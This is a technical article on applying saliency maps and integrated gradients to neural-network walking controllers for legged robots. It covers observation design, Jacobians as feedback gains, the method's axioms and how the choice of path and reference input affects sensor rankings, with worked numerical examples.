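# Attribution methods for robot locomotion policies: saliency maps and integrated gradients in continuous control

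## Learned walking controllers and the question of what they respond to

A learned walking controller is a neural network that turns a legged robot's sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers train the network in simulation rather than write its rules by hand. They reward a simulated robot for moving as instructed, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the robot walks. The resulting controller often walks very well, but engineers cannot tell from its weights whether a given motor command came mostly from the tilt of the body, the angle of a knee or the previous motor command. Attribution methods address this problem by scoring each input's contribution. Researchers first developed them for image classifiers, and walking controllers differ from image classifiers in ways that affect both how to compute the scores and how far to trust them.

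### What the network receives and what it outputs

Researchers call the trained network a policy. At each control step, it receives one vector of numbers, the observation, and returns another, the action. Most of the observation comes from the robot's own body. A typical four-legged robot has encoders in its joints, an inertial measurement unit (a package of accelerometers and gyroscopes) and contact sensors in its feet. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) lists their outputs as 12 joint angles, 12 joint velocities, three components of angular velocity, three for the direction of gravity relative to the body, and four on-or-off foot contacts.

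Designers add numbers that no sensor measures, such as the velocity that the operator wants and the policy's own previous action. They also multiply many of the readings by fixed factors before the network receives them. The observation that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, chose for the Unitree B1, a large and heavy quadruped, has 65 numbers:

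| Quantity | Numbers | Unit | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear acceleration of the body | 3 | m/s² | 0.7 |
| Angular velocity of the body | 3 | rad/s | 0.7 |
| Orientation (a quaternion) | 4 | none | 0.7 |
| Commanded velocity | 3 | m/s and rad/s | 1 |
| Joint angles, relative to the desired stance | 12 | rad | 1 |
| Joint velocities | 12 | rad/s | 1 |
| Torques applied at the previous step | 12 | N·m | 0.5 |
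| Previous action | 12 | none | 1 |
| Foot contacts | 4 | 0 or 1 | 2 |

Some policies receive a series of recent sensor readings instead of readings from a single moment. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes one for the ANYmal quadruped. It uses no camera or foot sensors, but the recent joint and body readings contain evidence of events, such as a foot catching on a step, that readings from a single moment may not reveal.

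On the output side, many policies produce joint-position targets, one desired angle for each of the 12 joints. A simple low-level controller then converts each target into a torque. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, give the law for their policy on the Unitree Go2, a smaller quadruped:

torque = Kp (target angle − measured angle) − Kd (joint velocity)

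The first term acts like a spring with stiffness Kp, pulling the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that resists motion. With a stiffness of 30 newton-metres per radian, a joint at rest 0.1 radians short of its target receives a torque of 3 newton-metres. A target therefore does not predict where the joint will go. A standing robot, for example, holds up its own weight using targets that its knees never reach. Dao and Fern's policy issues new targets 50 times a second and the low-level law runs 1,000 times a second, so the law computes about 20 successive torques from each target. Learned policies typically run at 50 to 100 steps a second.

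Other designs put the boundary elsewhere. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's network outputs 12 torques directly. They multiply its raw outputs by 30 so that early training explores torques that are modest compared with the roughly 140 newton-metres the motors can deliver. Lee and colleagues' network outputs 16 numbers that adjust each leg's stepping frequency and each foot's position, and a geometric calculation turns these into joint-position targets.

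Whether a policy outputs joint-position targets or torques matters for attribution, because an attribution explains the network's output, which may differ from what the motor does. Suppose a policy's target for one knee does not depend on that knee's velocity. The velocity's attribution is zero, but the torque still drops as the knee speeds up, because the low-level law subtracts Kd times the velocity. The measured angle also affects the torque directly. If the target moves by g radians for every radian of change in the angle, the torque changes by Kp (g − 1), not Kp g. Attributions for joint-position targets therefore omit the part of the robot's reaction that the low-level law supplies. A policy that outputs torques has to produce that part itself, so its attributions include it.

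### Training in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The simulator computes how the robot moves, a reward function scores each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favour actions that lead to higher total reward. In Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's reward function, the most heavily weighted terms favour a regular gait and a close match to the commanded velocity. Lighter penalties discourage tilting, slipping feet and abrupt changes of action. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy and uses experience the current policy has just gathered. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls PPO the de facto standard for legged robots.

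*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that training requires tens of millions of interactions. On real hardware, that would mean months of continuous running, with wear, falls and a person standing by to reset the robot. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz instead ran 4,096 simulated robots at once on one graphics card and finished in about 16 hours. Their network is small by current standards, with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units and roughly 200,000 weights. Because no simulator matches the real world exactly, they varied the foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1, scaled the masses of the robot's parts by 0.8 to 1.3, and shoved the robot every 10 to 15 seconds during training. They have so far tested the policy only in simulation.

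A reward function specifies what the robot should achieve but not which readings the network should use, and training can produce reactions that nobody designed. Lee and colleagues' robot acquired a foot-lifting reflex that its training never specified. On flat ground its left front foot rises at most 12.9 cm, but after catching on a step 16.8 cm high, the foot rose as far as 22.5 cm and cleared the step. An engineer who wants to know which signals trigger the reflex has to study the trained network.

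### From image classifiers to game players

An attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to one output at one moment. The simplest kind is saliency, the gradient of the output with respect to the input, usually taken as an absolute value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced it for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), noting that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classification in 2010.

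Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which scores a class as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image it is approximately linear, with weights equal to the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. To make a saliency map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

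They also used the maps in a 2013 contest on locating objects in photographs, deriving each object's position from the saliency map of a network trained only on image labels. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method was not limited to image labels. The gradient therefore indicates roughly where in the image the evidence lies. Later methods refine the idea. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

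Researchers soon computed gradient maps for networks that play Atari video games. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found these maps generally poor. They used a perturbation method instead, blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the network's outputs changed. They argued that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in any direction, including changes that no real screen would show, and this weakness is relevant to robots too.

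### What changes when the classifier becomes a controller

Explanations of a classifier usually concern one number, the score of the winning class, but a walking policy has no winning output. All 12 components of its action take effect together, and a component near zero is as much a command as a large one. The gradients form a matrix, the Jacobian, with a row for each action component and a column for each observation component. For the B1 policy, this matrix contains 780 gradients at each step, which at 50 steps a second would come to 39,000 per second of walking. Any readable result depends on how the analyst condenses them.

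Sensor readings also don't share a scale the way pixels do. The gradient of a target with respect to a joint angle is in radians per radian, while the gradient with respect to a joint velocity is in radians per radian-per-second. Comparing the two makes sense only after deciding how large a change in each reading is ordinary. By the chain rule, the multipliers in the table above also make the gradient with respect to a raw foot contact twice the gradient with respect to the scaled value that enters the network, and for a raw torque they make it half. Two analysts could therefore rank the same policy's inputs differently if one used gradients with respect to the raw readings and the other used gradients with respect to the scaled values.

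Saliency maps are also harder to check by eye when the inputs are joint measurements rather than images. Anyone can see whether the bright pixels in a saliency map for a photograph of a dog lie on the dog, which is a weak test but catches gross errors. But few people have any intuition about whether the velocity of the left hind knee should matter a third of the way through a stride.

A robot's sensor readings overlap heavily in the information they carry. Joint velocity is the rate of change of joint angle, and the body's motion follows largely from the motion of the legs on the ground. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, found that the quadruped readings they ranked highest for balance recovery correlate to some degree with all the others. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz left the body's linear velocity out of the observation,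 and their policy still followed velocity commands of up to 3.5 metres a second in simulation, so the remaining readings must have carried enough information about velocity. When two readings carry the same information, a network can use either or both, so a low score for one does not show that the robot can do without that information. The problem that Greydanus and colleagues described for images also returns here, because changing one reading slightly while holding the rest fixed can produce an observation that no physical robot would generate.

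A robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes its state and so the next observation, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. Game-playing agents also work in a closed loop, but a walking body is unstable, and small errors grow. Dao and Fern report that slight mismatches between simulation and hardware quickly become large deviations, and that a real robot's path can diverge even under identical actions. They therefore compared the overall distributions of readings and actions instead of comparing simulated and real motion moment by moment. An attribution covers only a single pass through the network, but a reading with a small effect on every command may be what keeps the robot upright, and the next few steps may cancel a large effect on one command.

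### Why engineers want attributions

One reason to ask what a controller responds to is to choose its sensors. A simulator can supply any quantity exactly, but on hardware some quantities are missing or unreliable. Yu and colleagues explain that a real robot has to estimate its body velocity, a common example, from its leg movements and measured acceleration. The direct way to compare sensors is to train a policy for each combination. *MARG* (2025) reports such a comparison for six sets of observations, with 50 trials over gaps, stepping stones and balance beams at a commanded speed of 0.9 metres a second. The choice of set changed performance significantly. Attribution could rank the sensors using a single trained policy, which would avoid much of this training if the ranking is right.

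Saliency maps can also reveal faults that behaviour alone does not. Greydanus and colleagues trained game-playing agents with a few extra pixels on the screen that encoded an expert player's next move. These agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them from ordinary agents by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly separated the two groups. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind, 35.5% picked the ordinary agent as the more robust before they saw the maps, and 58.1% did so afterwards. A walking policy could have a similar fault, such as relying on a foot-contact signal that is perfect in simulation but erratic on the robot.

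That possibility raises the question of whether a policy that walks in simulation will transfer to hardware. Policies with similar rewards can respond quite differently to their observations. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) compared two network designs on Boston Dynamics' Spot robot using the effective rank of the Jacobian, roughly the number of independent ways in which the observation affects the action. Over all states, the designs had nearly the same rank, at 9.77 and 9.85. Separating the states by gait phase, the position within the stride cycle, revealed a difference. In one design, the rank was 1.36 higher when most feet were in the air (swing) than when most were on the ground (stance). In the other, the gap was 0.11. The design with the larger gap had about half the joint jitter in simulation and also moved more smoothly on the physical robot.

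This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to screen policies before deployment, but it is an association across ten policies, five of each design. The design may produce both the smoother motion and the different Jacobian, and Tommaselli and colleagues say they have not shown a direct link between the two.

There is still little research on explaining such policies. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of the 54 that score the importance of inputs to a single decision, 32 use saliency maps, and only seven of those use gradients. Most experiments with saliency maps involve Atari games. Saulières describes saliency maps as limited to agents whose state is an image, which is fair for maps meant to be viewed. But gradients can be computed for any differentiable policy, and both Lee and colleagues and Yu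 and colleagues have computed saliency for four-legged robots. Neither study appears in the survey's table of such work.

Only 55 of the 238 papers squarely within the field also compare their method with another way of explaining an agent. Single actions are explained in 90 papers, but sequences of actions in only 13. This shortage is serious for walking robots because a fall can develop over many control steps without any single action causing it.

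## Gradients and integrated gradients for a policy with many outputs

Saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients each assign one score to each input-output pair, so a walking policy with 12 outputs has 12 sets of scores at every control step. Let x be the observation, with components xᵢ, and let fⱼ(x) be component j of the policy's action.

### The Jacobian

The gradient of output j with respect to input i measures how fast the output changes as that input changes and all the others stay fixed. These gradients are the entries of the Jacobian:

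Jⱼᵢ = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

If the observation changes by a small amount δx, the action changes by approximately J δx. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a typical policy, for the Unitree Go1 quadruped, with 48 inputs and 12 joint-position outputs, so its Jacobian has 576 entries. A fixed factor of 0.2 converts each raw output into radians away from the robot's normal stance, so an entry of 1 in the raw network's Jacobian means a joint target moves by 0.2 radians per unit of input.

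Deep-learning software computes gradients by working backwards from one output to all the inputs. Each backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian, so the Go1 policy needs 12 passes. These take little compute for a small network, but *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026), a study of camera-guided manipulation, deals with about 200,000 image features per camera view. It gives the action components random signs, adds them up and runs one backward pass on the total. The size of the result estimates the typical gradient over the group of outputs, but doesn't show which output responded.

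Tommaselli and colleagues compared two network designs for Spot by their effective rank, which is also computed from the Jacobian. They first averaged the Jacobian over many states, so gradients that change sign from state to state partly cancel. The singular values of the averaged matrix measure how strongly the policy responds along independent directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives proportions p, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p). It is close to 1 if one direction dominates, and equals 12 if a 12-output policy responds equally strongly in 12 directions.

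### The Jacobian as a feedback gain

Control engineers know the Jacobian of a linear feedback controller as its feedback gain, up to the sign convention. The controller multiplies the measured state x by a fixed gain matrix K. In the usual convention, which *Parallel Policy-Gradient Methods for Parameter Optimization of Nonlinear Feedback Controllers* (2026) follows, the control is u = −Kx, and differentiating u with respect to x gives J = −K. An entry of K might give the newton-metres of hip torque for each radian of body tilt. Saliency usually takes the absolute value of each entry of J, which discards the difference between pushing a joint back towards its resting angle and pushing it further away.

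Engineers already read such matrices entry by entry. *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019) includes a grid of the gains of a model-based controller for ANYmal standing on all four feet, with darker squares for larger gains. When the researchers made the controller's cost function depend on frequency, the direct gains from the robot's state to the contact forces fell about tenfold. Most of the feedback now ran from the state to auxiliary inputs, so anyone who looked only at the contact forces would have underestimated it.

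A neural policy is nonlinear, and its gain changes from moment to moment. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) expands a walking network around its current state and compares the result with a time-varying feedback gain. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) built the gain into the network. Their network receives only the motion to imitate and outputs a matrix Kₜ and a constant kₜ. The action is Kₜ times the robot's state, plus kₜ, plus the joint angles of the motion to imitate. The Jacobian of the action with respect to the robot's state is therefore exactly Kₜ. These policies imitated motions in simulation about as well as ordinary networks did, and they controlled a physical quadruped with an arm as it hopped and swung the arm. So a controller for quite dynamic motion can have attributions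 for the robot's own state that an engineer can read directly from a matrix, although its actions still depend nonlinearly on the motion to imitate.

Like a matrix of feedback gains, a policy's Jacobian omits the dynamics of the body. Suppose that an error x becomes 1.2x + u at the next step, where u is the control. Without control, the error grows by 20% a step, and with u = −0.3x it shrinks by 10% a step. A gain of 0.3 may look negligible next to the other entries of the matrix, but here it determines whether the robot falls. The Jacobian doesn't show this because the factor of 1.2 comes from the body. *Open-DiffLoco* (2026), which trains quadrupeds to walk without cameras, separates the effect of the body from that of the policy. If the method holds the action fixed while differentiating the next observation with respect to the current one, the derivative includes the robot's dynamics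 but does not include the feedback through the policy.

### Gradient times input

A large gain on body tilt contributes nothing to the command while the body is level. Gradient times input takes account of this by multiplying each gradient by the current value of the input:

xᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces the idea to linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. For the linear controller u = −Kx, the products for one output add up exactly to that output.

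The product of gradient and input depends on where zero lies on the input's scale. The Go1 policy receives joint angles relative to the normal stance, so all 12 joint angles score zero in that stance. An otherwise identical policy that received absolute angles would command the same motion, but the same joints would generally have nonzero scores. Multiplying an input by a constant does not change the product. If a designer doubles a foot-contact signal before it enters the network, the value doubles and the gradient halves.

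### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the current observation may also be unrepresentative of the policy's behaviour elsewhere. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces it with an average. The method requires a reference input x′, often all zeros, though for a robot the choice needs some care. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient over the line, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

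IGⱼᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In control terms, an integrated gradient is an average feedback gain multiplied by a displacement. In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) wrote the formula with one index for the input and another for the output, and this form applies unchanged to a policy. They applied it to a network that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and action, and used the scores to estimate which variables influence which.

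A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points on the line:

IGⱼᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, 2, …, m

Integrated gradients with 50 points and 12 outputs requires 600 gradient calculations per control step, which software can run in 12 batches. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, faced a similar computational load when they attributed to whole layers of neurons. They suspect that standard software is slow at this because its designers optimised it for one output and many inputs.

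### A saturated output

Suppose a policy has two inputs, a and b, and the single output tanh(3a + b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the output is tanh(3.5) = 0.998, close to the upper limit of 1, where tanh levels off. The slope of tanh at 3.5 is only 0.0036, so the gradient is 0.011 for a and 0.004 for b. Integrated gradients with a reference input of zero use the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5). At the point (t, 0.5t) on this line, the output is tanh(3.5t), and the average slope of tanh along the line is tanh(3.5)/3.5 = 0.285. Multiplying this average by each input's coefficient and value gives attributions of 0.86 for a and 0.14 for b.

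| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.011 | 0.004 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.856 | 0.143 | 0.998 |

Gradient times input accounts for about 1% of the output, whereas integrated gradients accounts for all of it. The tiny gradient is a nuisance for an image classifier, but for a controller it also describes the feedback, since at this moment the command will hardly react if a changes slightly. Engineers need the gradient to predict how the robot will respond to a small push, and integrated gradients to explain why the command is near its limit.

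In this example all three methods rank a above b, but saturation can also reverse a ranking. If the output is tanh(3a) + 0.1b, with the same inputs, the gradients are 0.030 for a and 0.1 for b, while integrated gradients gives 0.995 for a and 0.05 for b.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in the output. In the tanh(3a + b) example, 20 points give a total of 0.911, almost 9% too low, because the formula samples the far end of each interval, where the slope is already smaller. With 50 points the total is 0.963. Sampling the middle of each interval gives 0.998 with 20 points.

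### The axioms, one action component at a time

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms, which are properties they think every attribution method should have. They did this because they could not tell from experiments whether a problem came from the attribution method, the network, or unnatural test inputs.

Their first axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the reference input differ in only one component and produce different outputs, that component receives a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom for their example function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. With x = 0 as the reference, the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x is responsible for the whole change in output. A companion axiom requires a zero attribution for any input that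 does not affect the function's output.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, whatever their internal structure. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy this, but two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not. The guarantee does not cover policies that agree only on the observations a robot can produce, because these can be different functions. Suppose two sensors always report the same value v. One policy outputs the first reading, and another outputs twice the first reading minus the second. The robot will walk identically under either policy, but with a zero reference input, integrated gradients gives the two sensors attributions of v and 0 for the first policy, and 2v and −v for the second.

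Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in the output between the reference input and the actual input. For a policy it holds separately for each action component. Along the straight line, the rate at which output j changes is the sum over all inputs of ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating that rate from one end of the line to the other gives the total change:

Σᵢ IGⱼᵢ = fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)

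The argument applies to each output separately, so a 12-output policy has 12 such equations. If the left knee's target is 0.3 radians higher than at the reference input, the attributions in its row add up to 0.3 radians. Taking the absolute values of the attributions generally breaks this equality.

Integrated gradients also satisfies linearity, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions. This lets us convert attributions for joint-position targets into attributions for torques, because the low-level law is a weighted sum of the target, the joint's angle and its velocity, with weights Kp, −Kp and −Kd. Each input's attribution for the torque is Kp times its attribution for the target, except that the joint's own angle and velocity also affect the torque directly. The angle's score is therefore reduced by Kp times its change from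 the baseline, and the velocity's score by Kd times its change. With a stiffness of 30 newton-metres per radian, a tilt reading that accounts for 0.1 radians of the target accounts for 3 newton-metres of the torque. The result is exact when the policy issues its target, but the low-level law then keeps adjusting the torque until the next target.

Integrated gradients also gives the same scores in any units, as long as the analyst converts the reference input too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, call this property affine scale invariance and illustrate it with a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which both rescales a reading and moves its zero. For a robot, the scores stay the same whether readings are raw or scaled, a choice that changes plain gradients, and whether joint angles are absolute or relative,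 a choice that changes gradient times input.

### Random policies and policies with memory

During training, a policy usually samples each action from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's output. In Xie and colleagues' work, the standard deviation is 0.1 for every joint. After training, engineers generally send the mean itself to the robot, so the mean is the natural quantity to differentiate, as Tommaselli and colleagues did for Spot. Differentiating a sampled action with the random noise held fixed gives the same gradients unless the size of the noise depends on the observation.

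One can instead differentiate the log-probability of an action with respect to the observation. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every component, this gradient is the transposed Jacobian of the mean times (action − mean)/σ². Xie and colleagues note that it captures only one direction of the Jacobian at a time. The gradient is zero at the mean action, however strongly the policy responds to its sensors.

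Memory complicates the choice of inputs. *Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) describes a policy that receives both a history of the past two control steps and a recurrent state, a vector that a recurrent network updates at every step. Stored readings are additional inputs with their own attributions, but reading these attributions one by one can be misleading. Suppose a policy running at 50 steps a second estimates a joint's speed as 50 times the difference between its current and previous angles, which are 0.52 and 0.50 radians. With a zero reference input, the attributions are 26 and −25. Both are much larger in magnitude than the estimated speed of 1 radian per second, and only their sum, which equals that speed, is informative.

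An analyst can treat a policy's recurrent state as an input, but this gives a score for the past as a whole without showing which earlier readings mattered. The analyst can instead treat the action as a function of the entire series of observations and differentiate back through the earlier updates. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the outputs of a recurrent translation network to the words of the source sentence, and needed 100 to 1,000 points on the line because the network was so nonlinear. They also warn that an explanation is incomplete if it covers only one of the routes from an input to the output, and freezing the recurrent state removes such a route.

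Old sensor readings can also affect a motor through memory outside the network, even if the network itself has none. The Go1 policy receives its own previous action, which depends on earlier sensor readings. Yu and colleagues apply one low-pass filter to the sensor readings before they enter the network and another to the targets it outputs.

### Kinks, ties and switches

Many networks use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) shows that a ReLU controller with one input, one hidden layer and no bias terms is equivalent to two feedback gains, one for positive inputs and one for negative. If the gains are 2 and 5, the saliency jumps between these values whenever the input changes sign, which may happen constantly when the controller holds the input near zero. Integrated gradients from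 a zero reference input does not jump here, because by completeness the score of a single input equals the change in the output, which is continuous.

The original proof of completeness, by Sundararajan and colleagues, also has a gap involving kinks. It assumes a function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that this is not enough. The counterexample is the Cantor staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. The paper proves completeness for functions with limited steepness, provided they are differentiable at almost every point on the line from baseline to input. Ordinary networks have limited steepness, but differentiability along the line can fail when two inputs tie. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere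 on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Software will return an answer there anyway. It can compute the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. If it sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero, the first version gives all the credit to x₂ and the second gives it all to x₁, which violates implementation invariance. Exact ties are unlikely with noisy sensors, but a simulated robot in a perfectly symmetrical stance can produce them. Near a tie, the scores are well defined but unstable. At (1.01, 1) the first input receives all the credit, and at (1, 1.01) the second does. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that ReLU and max functions can make integrated gradients oversensitive to the input. For networks with smoothly varying gradients, they bounded how fast the attributions can change.

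True jumps in the output are worse, because if a rule switches the action abruptly when a signal passes a threshold, the gradient is zero on both sides and the attributions miss the switch entirely. Jumps in an input are less of a problem. The foot-contact signals in Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's policy are either on or off, so the gradient measures the effect of a slight change in contact that never occurs. Integrated gradients also evaluates the network at fractional contacts. If the contact is the only input that differs from the reference input, completeness guarantees that its score equals the real change in the output. If other readings differ as well, the division of credit depends partly on how the network responds to contact values such as 0.4, which it never encountered in training.

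### Do the axioms single out one method?

The straight line is only one way to get from the reference input to the actual input. Any path γ(t) between them gives an attribution method:

Aⱼᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × (dγᵢ/dt) dt

All these path methods satisfy completeness, but they can divide the credit very differently. For tanh(3a + b), with a = 1 and b = 0.5 as before:

| Path from the reference input to the actual input | a | b |
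|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.856 | 0.143 |
| Change a first, then b | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| Change b first, then a | 0.536 | 0.462 |
| Change a, then b; return a to zero, then b; change a, then b again | 1.454 | −0.456 |

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and linearity and give unused inputs zero scores. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal reference values receive equal scores. However, they acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can satisfy the same axioms.

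Both claims were too strong. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule for choosing paths that gives a straight line when the two inputs have equal values at both ends of the path, and generally a curve otherwise. The rule preserves symmetry because the symmetry axiom applies only when the inputs are equal in this way. Lerma and Lucas regard their rule as artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line.

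The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that in cost-sharing, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition holds for neural networks, and without them the axioms also allow paths that double back, like the one in the last row of the table. A method that always follows that path satisfies all four axioms but gives b a score of −0.456, even though raising b always raises the output. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if moving any input towards its actual value never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy all the axioms are then those that follow a path on which no input doubles back, or average over such paths. The first three rows of the table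 still qualify.

More axioms can narrow the choice to one method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that, among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients has both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. Another of their results uses proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the inputs' sum. In the example, tanh(3a + b) depends only on the sum of 3a, which is 3, and b, which is 0.5, so proportionality and scale invariance together require scores in a ratio of six to one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for dividing money than for explaining networks, and they doubt that a single best method exists. Their results also cover only one output at a time, so they apply to each row of a policy's attributions but not to how the rows should be combined.

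Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients, proposes a different extra axiom. If the analyst rotates the coordinates so that the input lies along a single axis, that axis should receive all the credit. The post is about hidden layers, which have no obvious natural coordinates. The argument is weaker for a robot's sensors, because rotating the three components of the gravity direction makes sense but mixing a knee angle with a body velocity does not. One commenter argued that nobody needs completeness, and a reply defended it as a way to keep the scores properly normalised. That defence is stronger for a joint target than for a hidden layer, because the scores sum to an angle that an engineer can check.

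Much of the recent work concerns the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that a few axioms determine the formula once the path is chosen, so the path is the only choice left. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, acknowledges that the case for the straight line is stronger because several sets of axioms lead to it. But each set still relies on assumptions, because it fixes the kind of method and the path in advance.

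Some methods replace the straight-line path with one meant to give cleaner attribution maps. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network, moving the inputs with the smallest gradients first. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows curved paths that also depend on the network. Both papers offer proofs that their paths preserve symmetry, though the second notes that only the straight line does so for every function, while other paths may do so for a particular function. For a walking policy, however, each of the 12 action components would have its own path, so linearity would fail and an engineer could no longer convert attributions for targets into attributions for torques.

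Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a path that introduces the broad structure of an image before its fine detail. They set this order with a singular value decomposition of the difference between the image and the reference input. An observation from a single moment is a list of numbers with only one singular component, so for most walking policies their method would reduce to the straight-line path. They also caution that neither path guarantees that the scores are faithful to the network.

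Overlapping sensors are a bigger problem for robots than speckled images. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) shows that copies of one important input can take all the top places in an integrated gradients ranking and push out other useful inputs. Its method computes the scores, fixes the highest-scoring inputs at their actual values, and repeats the calculation for the rest. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) bases the path on a causal graph that the analyst supplies. It keeps completeness, symmetry and implementation invariance but gives up one of the standard axioms. For a robot, physics provides part of the graph, since torques cause accelerations, which change the velocities and then the angles. The policy closes the loop by turning those angles into the next torques, so the analyst would have to represent each time step separately in the graph.

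## Choosing the reference input, the output and the summary

To rank a robot's sensors, an analyst must choose which reference input to compare with, which output to explain, and how to condense thousands of scores into one per sensor. The axioms do not determine these choices, and each choice can reverse the ranking.

### Four reference inputs, three rankings

Suppose a policy sets the target of one knee, in radians, to

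0.5 × knee angle + 0.5 × forward velocity + 2 × forward tilt

The knee angle is absolute, and the tilt is the forward component of the gravity direction, which is zero when the body is level. At one moment the knee is at 1.6 radians, the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second, and the tilt is 0.10, which corresponds to about six degrees. This policy is linear, so each input's integrated gradient is its coefficient times the difference between its actual and reference values.

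| Reference input (knee, velocity, tilt) | Knee angle | Velocity | Tilt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Standing pose (1.4, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Average over a stride (1.5, 0.48, 0.03) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Two visited states, scores averaged: (1.2, 0.46, 0.01) and (1.8, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The knee angle ranks first when the reference input is all zeros, velocity when it is the standing pose, and tilt when it is the stride average. The coefficients are the same in every row, so the ranking changes only because the distances from the reference input change.

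The last row is a small example of expected gradients, a method that draws many reference inputs from a distribution and averages the scores. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the reference inputs. For a linear policy this gives the same result as using the average state, but for a nonlinear one it generally does not. The result also changes if the analyst averages the scores' absolute values. The knee angle was 0.4 radians lower in one visited state than in the state being explained, and 0.2 radians higher in the other. These differences no longer partly cancel, so the knee angle scores 0.15, which is higher than tilt.

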